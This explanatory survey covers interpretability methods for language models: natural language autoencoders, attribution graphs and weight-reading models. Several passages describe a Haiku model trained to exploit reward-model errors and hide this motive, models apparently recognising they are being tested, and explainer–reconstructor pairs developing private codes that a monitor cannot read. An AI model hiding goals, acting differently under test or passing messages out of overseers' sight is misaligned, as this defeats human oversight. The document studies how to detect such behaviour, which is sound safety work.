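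To test whether the copy leads because its vectors match the target's, researchers could multiply every activation from the target by the same random rotation matrix before giving it to any explainer. The rotation keeps all the information, including every length and angle, but the vectors no longer match the copy's. The copy and the outsider would then both need a trained map. If the copy's lead on features and whole activations disappeared, matching vectors would have been the cause.

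To test for self-simulation, researchers could, for example, teach a copy of Qwen to answer some chemistry questions differently, then train it to explain the original Qwen on other subjects. If the copy describes its own new answers when asked about the original's chemistry, it is simulating. Researchers could also ask questions that an explainer can't answer by working out the target's output, such as which of two hints mattered when both point to the same letter.

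Larger outsiders have so far been tested only at a disadvantage. The 70B model had a weak map, and Opus read only the text. The patching and hint comparisons used no model above about 8 billion parameters. A fair test would give a much larger model the same labels as the copy, a map trained on plenty of ordinary text, and permission to run the target. It would count only the questions on which the two models' own behaviour differs.

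## Can an explanation be checked by rebuilding the activation from it?

Most tests of explanations need a known right answer, such as a feature's label or a fact in the target's input text. For an ordinary activation in the most capable model available, nobody has that answer, and no stronger model exists to supply it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that scores explanations without a known answer. A second network receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation from it. If it succeeds, the explanation must have contained information about that activation.

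The researchers call the pair of networks a natural language autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. Both networks start as copies of the target model, so a larger target means a larger explainer and checker.

### From activation to text and back

The explainer receives an activation *h* in place of one word in a fixed prompt that asks for a description of it, and writes a few short paragraphs. The second network, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its final vector into a guess, *ĥ*. Training minimises the average squared error

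*L* = 𝔼‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

over many activations and the explanations sampled for them. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 first, so the loss ignores how long the original vector was.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on this error. The explainer affects the error only through the words it samples, so it needs reinforcement learning. For the open models, the explainer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training then makes the explanations with the smallest errors more likely.

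The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − 𝔼‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / 𝔼‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one only as accurate as guessing the average scores 0.

Suppose two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing it gives a squared error of 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), its squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2. The FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. This single figure doesn't show that the second error is four times the first.

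### A start from written summaries

A plain copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read texts cut off at random points and write summaries listing what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the explainer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

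Reinforcement learning then raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took many more steps than the last. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 90 GPU-hours for an activation oracle that explains a 70-billion-parameter model.

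Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations turned into garbled text while FVE kept rising. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style also helps keep the explanations in English. To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

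### Results on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested the explanations on five tasks with known answers. In one task, as Bazzani and Mossing describe it, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square is beside a correct answer every time or a wrong answer every time, and the explanation should reveal which.

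Scores on the five tasks rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A model that only read the original text would probably do well on every task, so the results are useful for comparing explainers but don't show that an explainer is necessary.

Of the three models, Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout, yet its explanations did best on four of the five tasks. The researchers warn against reading the results as a controlled comparison of scale, because they chose the training budget and settings separately for each model. With that caveat, the results might suggest that a more capable model's activations are harder to rebuild but that the model explains them better. In the autoencoders they released for open models, FVE instead rose with size from 7 to 70 billion parameters, according to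 *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. FVE is also a poor measure for comparing models, because each model's activations vary in different ways and some of that variation may be easier to put into words.

### Changing an answer by editing the explanation

The reconstructor allows a new kind of test, in which researchers edit an explanation and turn the edited text back into a vector. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations of its activations at the end of the formula did.

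The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized", rebuilt an activation from each version of the text, and took the difference:

Δ = *R*(edited explanation) − *R*(original explanation)

where *R* is the reconstructor. They averaged Δ over five explanations and added a multiple of it to the target's activation at that one token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random vector. The edit changed how the explanation described the reward, without inserting the number that Opus was supposed to give, so the vector wasn't simply promoting a word from the edited text.

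The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also offer a weaker reading of the result. The difference vector contains the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as it would if the prompt included a statement that even numbers are penalised. That could happen even if the original explanation was wrong about what the activation represented. Adding the same vector at a token whose explanation doesn't mention rewards would test this. If the answers changed just as much, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether the explanation was true.

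### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

In a more practical test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 such errors, for example a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide this. The agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits by questioning it.

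Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time when it had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. When the agent could search only the early training data, which included the documents about the invented paper, searching worked well and the explanations didn't help further. When it could search all the training data, it mostly looked in the later stages, and the explanations raised its success rate.

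Guessing from the conversation can't easily explain these results, because a recipe with chocolate doesn't suggest a fictional paper about reward models. But the explainer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the same knowledge in its weights and may have supplied the motive itself instead of reading it from the activation. An auditor would benefit either way, but the explanation describes the activation only if the explainer read the motive there. Testing an explainer built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show which happened.

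The choice of layer mattered too. The successful autoencoder explained a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations of a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but never the motive. Someone auditing a model for an unknown motive wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

### Claims that can and can't be checked

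Anyone who has the original text can check an explanation's claims about it. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests of the Opus 4.6 explainer, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

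The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training while FVE rose, so better reconstruction did not make the explanations more truthful. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes and repeated claims. This removes random inventions but wouldn't catch a mistake the explainer makes every time.

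The most useful claims are the hardest to check, such as the claim that a model believes it is being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can look up whether the model believed this, so the researchers made prompts more realistic and separately added vectors that should strengthen or weaken the belief. The measured rate generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

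### Identifying an activation without describing it

A passport number identifies a person without describing them. Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can do the same for an activation, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to tell which activation it was. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this. Suppose a function π replaces words consistently and reversibly, for instance exchanging "cat" and "treaty" everywhere. If the explainer writes π(*z*) instead of *z*, and the reconstructor reverses the exchange before reading, then

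*R*(π⁻¹(π(*z*))) = *R*(*z*)

and every reconstruction is unchanged. FVE stays the same, but a person now reads about treaties when the activation concerned cats. No reconstruction score can rule this out. In practice, the initial summaries and the penalty on changes of style keep such exchanges rare, which means that the explanations owe their ordinary meaning to these and not to the check.

*Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) shows that descriptions that usually identify the right activation can still get the details of the text wrong. Chalnev independently developed much the same method for a middle layer of Qwen3-8B. When the reconstructor rebuilt an activation from its description, the closest match among 1,000 candidates was the right one 95.7% of the time. Yet one description, for a problem in which Alice gives away apples, was about Sarah giving away marbles.

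Chalnev also had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions and compared its answers with those of linear probes trained on the activations. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the last token of each text.

| Question | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Is this news about sport? | 94.2 | 91.5 |
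| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5 | 50.7 |

Adding texts in other languages to the training data raised the last figure to 78.5. The comparison favours the probes, since each was trained for one question, while a description had to include the relevant fact unprompted. But on arithmetic, the descriptions never contained the right two-digit answer, even though a probe could recover the answer's first digit from the same position every time.

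The high matching rate is weak evidence that the descriptions are complete. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits, the information in ten independent yes-or-no facts, so a description can contain enough to identify the activation and still omit the fact somebody wants to know.

Denamganaï tested this with closer alternatives. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account and several fluent alternatives, each with one or two claims changed. A monitor then ranked the accounts using the explanation of one activation. Its score measures how much better it ranked them than when it used an explanation from a different conversation, with 100% meaning a perfect ranking.

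For Qwen2.5-7B, monitors had gains of 58 to 74% at identifying which conversation an account belonged to. When a language model used the explanation to separate the true account from its rivals, it gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. It gained 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. An activation oracle gained 19%, little better than the Qwen explainer, so the problem isn't specific to natural language autoencoders.

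Another test was to determine whether a hint had caused the target's answer, which was impossible to tell from the conversation. A linear probe could detect this in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

### Good reconstructions from false explanations

If the reconstruction score rewarded truth, training should correct an explainer that starts out making false claims. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using deliberately false summaries written by Claude for the first stage. The rates of true claims come from a lenient judge that gave partial credit.

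| Initial summaries | FVE before and after reinforcement learning | True claims before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21 → 7.6 |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.7 |

The explainer that started with falsehoods ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the one that started with ordinary summaries, but its explanations were still almost entirely wrong. Even the explainer that started with ordinary summaries became less truthful during reinforcement learning. Truthfulness stayed flat for the Claude models, and the difference is perhaps because this model was much smaller and trained on few documents.

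Training did remove content that didn't help reconstruction. When Claude added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 steps. The false summaries were harder to remove because they did help. They usually quoted the last token correctly, and an explainer trained on only the final paragraph of ordinary summaries still reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing similarly found that a reconstructor given just the last 12 tokens of the original text, and no explanation, reached 0.64 for Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor can therefore reach an FVE in the range reported for the Claude models without any account of what the target was computing.

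The result also weakens the claim that this check doesn't need a stronger model. Most of what is true in Qwen's explanations seems to have come from Claude's summaries, and Claude is far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B. For Opus 4.6, the summaries came from an earlier Claude model. Those may be good enough, since they mostly describe the text, but they leave the explainer without examples of true descriptions of unfamiliar concepts.

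### False details that help the reconstructor

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by changing one at a time and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. In the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a noticeable effect. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Still, if changing a claim doesn't affect the score, training does not push the model to correct it.

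*Fixing Rewards for NLA to Reduce Confabulation* (2026) seems to contradict this. In an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing all names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while replacing topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. Yet about 90% of those specific details had no support in the text. Both results can be right, since Dingeto changed one claim and left the others in place. A false name can also be informative, because "James" in place of "Mike" still indicates a man's first name, and the reconstructor may have learned which false names tend to go with which activations.

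Dingeto found clearer cases of this in small models trained on artificial texts, where every fact was known. In all five ordinary runs, the explainer and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor could hardly use this wording, though it could still use the true claims. A second, independent reconstructor can therefore expose a code. It can't help with details that the activation never contained, which Dingeto thinks was the main problem in the released Qwen autoencoder.

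### Training the target to be easier to explain

Dingeto tried several ways to make the explainer more truthful without changing the target, and none worked. The alternative was to train the target itself with an extra term:

*L* = *L*(next token) + *w* · *L*(chosen facts)

The second term comes from small linear classifiers that read the target's activations and predict facts picked in advance, such as which of 64 words occurred recently. The target learns to keep those facts easy to read, and *w* sets the term's weight. Afterwards, Dingeto discards the classifiers and trains a new explainer and reconstructor.

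In the artificial setting, the new explainers almost always gave the chosen facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, 44% of the words attributed to the text in explanations actually appeared there, compared with 6% for an ordinary copy of the model. The extra training had no clear effect on how well the model predicted text with 64 words, but it made predictions worse with 512.

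More than half of the stated words were still wrong, and a linear probe read the same activations more accurately than the explainer did. The probe is mainly useful for checking the explainer. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen words, it rated the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model. The special training gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set.

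This approach requires deciding in advance what the target should make readable and having correct labels for it. That is feasible for words in a text, but not for a concept that only the target has learned. The benefit also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the extra term is kept. And the target may store a fact without using it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that contained the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

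### Repairs to the explainer

Bazzani and Mossing changed the explainer's input and reward but kept the same reconstruction target. Their ordinary autoencoder was trained only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. For some models with a secret word, its explainer named the word more often when given an activation from an earlier layer. They therefore gave a new explainer the activations of 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. The new explainer was better at finding those secret words and at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests.

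They also added one vector that combines the activations of all earlier tokens, weighted by attention. This mainly helped identify the period when a book was written. Giving the explainer 12 neighbouring activations separately had a similar benefit, but the explainer then copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text, up from about three. Another version learned to explain activations averaged over up to 256 tokens, so one explanation can cover a longer passage.

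The third change addresses false claims directly. For the last 50 training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and with several possible continuations, and the score it gave became part of the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The explainer got worse at detecting inserted concepts, but its results on the other tests did not clearly get worse.

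An earlier attempt to use this reward throughout training had made the explanations vague. For a text about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary explainer wrongly placed the programme at Berkeley and Loyola. The explainer rewarded for accuracy throughout training gave a safer but less informative description of an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation".

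*Fixing Rewards for NLA to Reduce Confabulation* uses a simpler reward, the share of names and numbers in an explanation that also appear in the text. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. Accurate details can thus be as useful to the reconstructor as false ones. But an explainer could also increase this reward by copying names out of the activation, without getting better at describing what the target does with them.

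Bazzani and Mossing also found that results on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, explanations got worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer and the period of a book, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the explainer drops information useful to an auditor when other information helps more to rebuild the activation.

Their accuracy reward again relies on a judge much stronger than the target model, although a weaker one might be good enough, since it only has to compare claims with a text. The judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the target model's inner state, because it can't check them.

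## Do explained parts add up to an explained model?

Even with a true description of every feature in a model, researchers would not know why it gave a particular answer. They would still have to identify the features that mattered, work out how these affected one another, and put the result in a form a person can follow. For example, labels for the features that represent Dallas, Texas and capitals don't explain how the model gets to "Austin". According to an old argument, no system could finish this job for a model as complex as itself.

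### The argument from complexity

The argument goes as follows:

1. To explain a system fully is to represent all its detail.
2. Representing all that detail takes at least as much capacity as the system has.
3. An explainer also needs some capacity for the work of explaining, so no system can fully explain itself or anything more complex.

The economist Friedrich Hayek used an argument of this kind in *The Sensory Order* (1952) to conclude that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

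A full explanation in this sense can be easy to get and useless. The 16-gigabyte file that stores Llama 3.1 8B's 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, contains every detail of the model. People want an explanation that leaves most of this out. Hayek accepts such explanations. Someone can understand how a clock turns its hands at a steady speed without being able to predict where the hands will be at a given moment. He calls this an "explanation of the principle" and thinks people can have one of their own brains.

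How much an explanation can omit depends on its purpose. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks. An explanation of why a model confuses two chemicals can omit nearly everything else in the model. But little can be omitted if the goal is to rule out that the model will ever sabotage its users' work, because the omitted part might cause the sabotage.

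The claim about capacity is weaker than it sounds. In Hayek's proof, an object has *n* yes-or-no properties, which can occur in 2ⁿ combinations. A device that responds differently to each combination therefore needs at least 2ⁿ responses, and Hayek concludes that the device must be more complex than the object. But he measures the object by its properties and the device by its possible responses. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, yet another ten switches can record any of them. If both are measured the same way, the recorder only has to be as complex as what it records.

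Hayek adds that an explainer must also represent how each part would behave in other situations. This takes more capacity, but a short rule can cover many situations, as the rules of addition do.

The explainer also doesn't need to hold all of this in memory. A person with a notebook can keep accounts that are far too long to remember, and a 4-billion-parameter model can save its descriptions of a larger model to disk. Hayek even accepts that people who know the principles of the brain might build a machine that predicts what a brain will do.

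Complete self-explanation leads to a regress, because the explanation would have to cover the act of explaining, then the explanation of that act, and so on. This doesn't impede the research on language models, because the explainer describes a saved copy of the target with fixed parameters and doesn't have to describe its own activity at the same time.

A more serious problem is whether an explainer can treat the pieces separately. Hayek thought this impossible for a mind, since every mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others. Something similar applies to language models, because a feature's effect depends on the later parts of the model that take it as input. But the dependence may be limited. Tracing the Dallas circuit in Llama picked out 257 neurons, fewer than one in a thousand of the model's total, and short descriptions of all 257 fit easily into one prompt.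 An explainer would have much more trouble if a behaviour depended on a million parts that nobody could summarise in groups. The complexity argument can't settle which case is typical, so experiments are needed to find out.

### Counting the descriptions

The sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B have about 131,000 features in each of 32 layers, or 4.2 million in all. At the prices Paulo and colleagues reported, describing them all would cost less than $1,000, and scoring the descriptions by detection would cost about $25,000. A person who spent five seconds on each description would need 5,800 hours, nearly three years of full-time work. Larger models have more layers and probably need more features in each. A model with 100 layers and three million features per layer would have 300 million features.

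Many copies of an explainer can describe features in parallel, but the work of combining their descriptions is harder to divide. The 4.2 million features form about 8.8 trillion pairs, and someone has to find the pairs whose features are related, even though most are not.

Explanations of activations accumulate even faster, because every new text produces new activations to explain. If a natural language autoencoder writes 500 tokens about each activation, a 10,000-token conversation produces 5 million tokens of explanation for a single layer. A person would need about half an hour to read the conversation and 250 hours to read the explanations.

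An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched such explanations from five of these conversations for mentions of languages, and found that the model represented the language well before writing in it. The explanations also suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native speaker of English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The search worked because they already knew what had gone wrong and which words to look for, so it wouldn't have revealed a problem that nobody had noticed.

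Another model could read all 5 million tokens. If they don't fit into its input, it has to summarise them in several rounds, and each round can lose an important detail or add a false one.

### How researchers trace a circuit

To join parts into a mechanism, researchers trace an attribution graph, a map of the parts that contributed to one answer and of their effects on each other. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They run the model on a prompt and add up its scores for the five most likely next tokens. Call this total *T*. For each neuron, with activation *m*, they then calculate

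*α* = *m* · ∂*T*/∂*m*

The second factor is the rate at which *T* changes as *m* changes, so *α* estimates how much of *T* comes from that neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2 and *T* rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, *α* is 0.6. The researchers keep a neuron if its *α* is above 0.5% of *T*, so this neuron would stay in the graph if *T* were 100. They calculate the strength of the connections between the remaining neurons in a similar way.

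The method is fast because one backward pass through the model gives the rates for all neurons, whereas switching neurons off one at a time would require a new run for each. But the researchers have to treat the model's nonlinear steps as multipliers fixed at their values on this prompt. The graph is therefore an approximation and covers only one prompt. Researchers can test it by suppressing or amplifying parts of the model and observing the answer.

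Most graphs still have too many nodes for a person to interpret, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Researchers therefore group nodes that seem to do the same job and give each group a label. Doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph.

### Models that label circuits

ADAG automates most of this work. It groups neurons by the input tokens that raised their activations and the output tokens they made more or less likely. Two neurons count as similar only if they resemble each other in both respects. This avoids relying on the words next to an active token, which may not explain why the neuron activated. When Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from every layer of Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

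The 8-billion-parameter explainer that Choi and colleagues trained then describes which inputs matter to each group, and Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the group's effect on the output. Out of several candidate descriptions, the pipeline keeps the one with the highest simulation score. For eight groups of neurons in the task about state capitals, the average scores were:

| Description of | Written by people | Written by models |
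|---|---|---|
| Inputs that matter | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Effect on the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The explainer for the inputs started as a copy of the target, so a model no larger than its target did about as well as people. However, selecting among several attempts by the same score probably helped the models. The explainer also had a fairly easy job, describing highlighted words after tracing and grouping had found what belonged together. People still had to choose the number of groups, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, combined the descriptions into the final labels.

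In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) left the grouping to a language model as well. They studied Gemma 2 2B and used GPT-5 mini, whose size OpenAI has not published, for all the labelling. GPT-5 mini first described each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches of 50, and merged or dropped groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

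On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, GPT-5 mini found a group of features for the unmentioned state or country 97 times. It missed the relevant features twice, and once the graph didn't contain any. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

But GPT-5 mini received only the prompt and a list of descriptions, with no information about the connections in the graph. Anyone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can guess from these that a group of Texas features is the missing step. On arithmetic, where general knowledge helps less, GPT-5 mini's labels were too coarse to capture known structure. A label such as "numbers" could be true of every feature involved without explaining how the model adds.

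Mistakes in labels also compound. If a circuit has four groups and each label has an independent 80% chance of being right, all four are right only 41% of the time. An experiment on the whole circuit can reveal an error, but somebody then has to find out which label is wrong.

A graph for one prompt also doesn't show what the model does on others. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They reviewed ten by hand and present two. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage doesn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had apparently represented the river before naming it.

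At about 5 cents per graph, labelling all 1,000 would cost around $50, so this kind of search is cheap. But people looked at only 1% of the graphs, and nobody reviews a graph that the judge wrongly rates as dull. The sample is also likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one text in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a text.

### Reading raw weights

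A model's weights and architecture determine what it does on every possible input, so an explainer that could read the weights would not depend on a sample of texts. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, proposed training a model to do this. Much of the earlier work had tried to predict simpler things from weights, such as a network's training settings or test performance.

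In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave the job to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They describe it as reading weights "natively", but the experiments differed a great deal in what Astra could use. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, sorted them by network size and tools:

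| Network | Weights | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game players | 17,000 | Weights as text | Named 4 of 4 games |
| Image generators | 24,000 | Weights as text | Named 3 of 3 shapes |
| Car controller | 172,000 | Weights as text, one recorded failure | Repaired it |
| Small language models | 7.2 million | Python | Named 3 of 3 training languages |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python | Couldn't identify the flattering version |
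| Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python, attention patterns on up to 16 texts | Identified it in 3 of 3 pairs |

Astra read the weights directly only in networks of up to 172,000 weights. The car controller failed all 256 attempts before Astra changed 3.5% of its weights, and succeeded in all 1,024 test runs afterward. This is a strong result, but it comes from one edit to one network.

The game-playing networks were unusually easy to interpret. Each took a 10 by 10 grid with five labelled channels, such as "agent" and "moving objects". These 500 inputs fed into 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connected a labelled square directly to the first layer. In the Breakout network, the large weights for the agent lay along the bottom row, where the game's paddle is. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used a few lines of Python to plot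 the sizes of these weights as a heat map, and thinks most people could recognise at least three of the four games from it.

Much smaller models than Astra can do this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model named Pac-Man after 46 minutes with a stated confidence of 72%, Breakout after 52 minutes with 88%, and Pong after 65 minutes with 75%. It was still working on Freeway, a less familiar game, when Willison published the results.

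Even so, the language model had about 1.6 million times as many parameters as the network it read. If its reading time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, the 46 minutes it spent on Pac-Man would become nearly 140 years for a network of its own size. Many copies could share the work, but then another model would have to combine their partial findings.

A weight in the middle of a language model connects one unlabelled number to another. To learn what the weight does, even a faster reader would first have to find out what both numbers represent, which is the same work that researchers do with neurons and features.

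The experiments with language models fit this. For the small language models, the researchers removed the input and output layers, and Astra named the training language with confidences of only 48 to 62% among three options. It did much better at finding the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its list matched the measured heads exactly in all three models. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra found these heads with an already published method. Astra also had to decide which of two versions of Gemma 3 was sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with the user. From the weights alone, Astra failed in all four attempts. It succeeded only when it could observe the model's attention on texts Astra had chosen, and three correct choices would happen by chance one time in eight.

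Astra also wrote networks from scratch, and its Breakout player scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network the researchers had trained. This is little evidence of how well Astra can explain a network, because it did not have to infer the strategy from the weights. It devised the strategy itself (find where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then turned it into weights.

### Finding one fault by experiment

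In the best-known experiment, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra could use Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and Astra's prompt mentioned this as a possible problem. Astra wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, compared the activations they produced, and found a direction that two layers added to the residual stream when the model repeated itself. It then removed this direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

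Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, which supports the diagnosis. The same approach did almost nothing for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. So the edit removed an obstacle and didn't teach the model any math. The result may also depend on luck, because Astra had one attempt at each budget and reached only 14.1% with 25 runs instead of 50.

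*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. Astra did make one unusually good choice in using short texts it had written, which gave a much more effective direction than Qwen's own long answers did.

Astra formed a hypothesis about another model's internals, tested it and repaired the fault, while nearly all of the target model remained unexplained. Astra was far more capable than its 0.8-billion-parameter target, but much of the procedure would also work on a larger model, because Python does the arithmetic on the activations. The hard part would be noticing the fault, since not every fault is as obvious as text that repeats itself.
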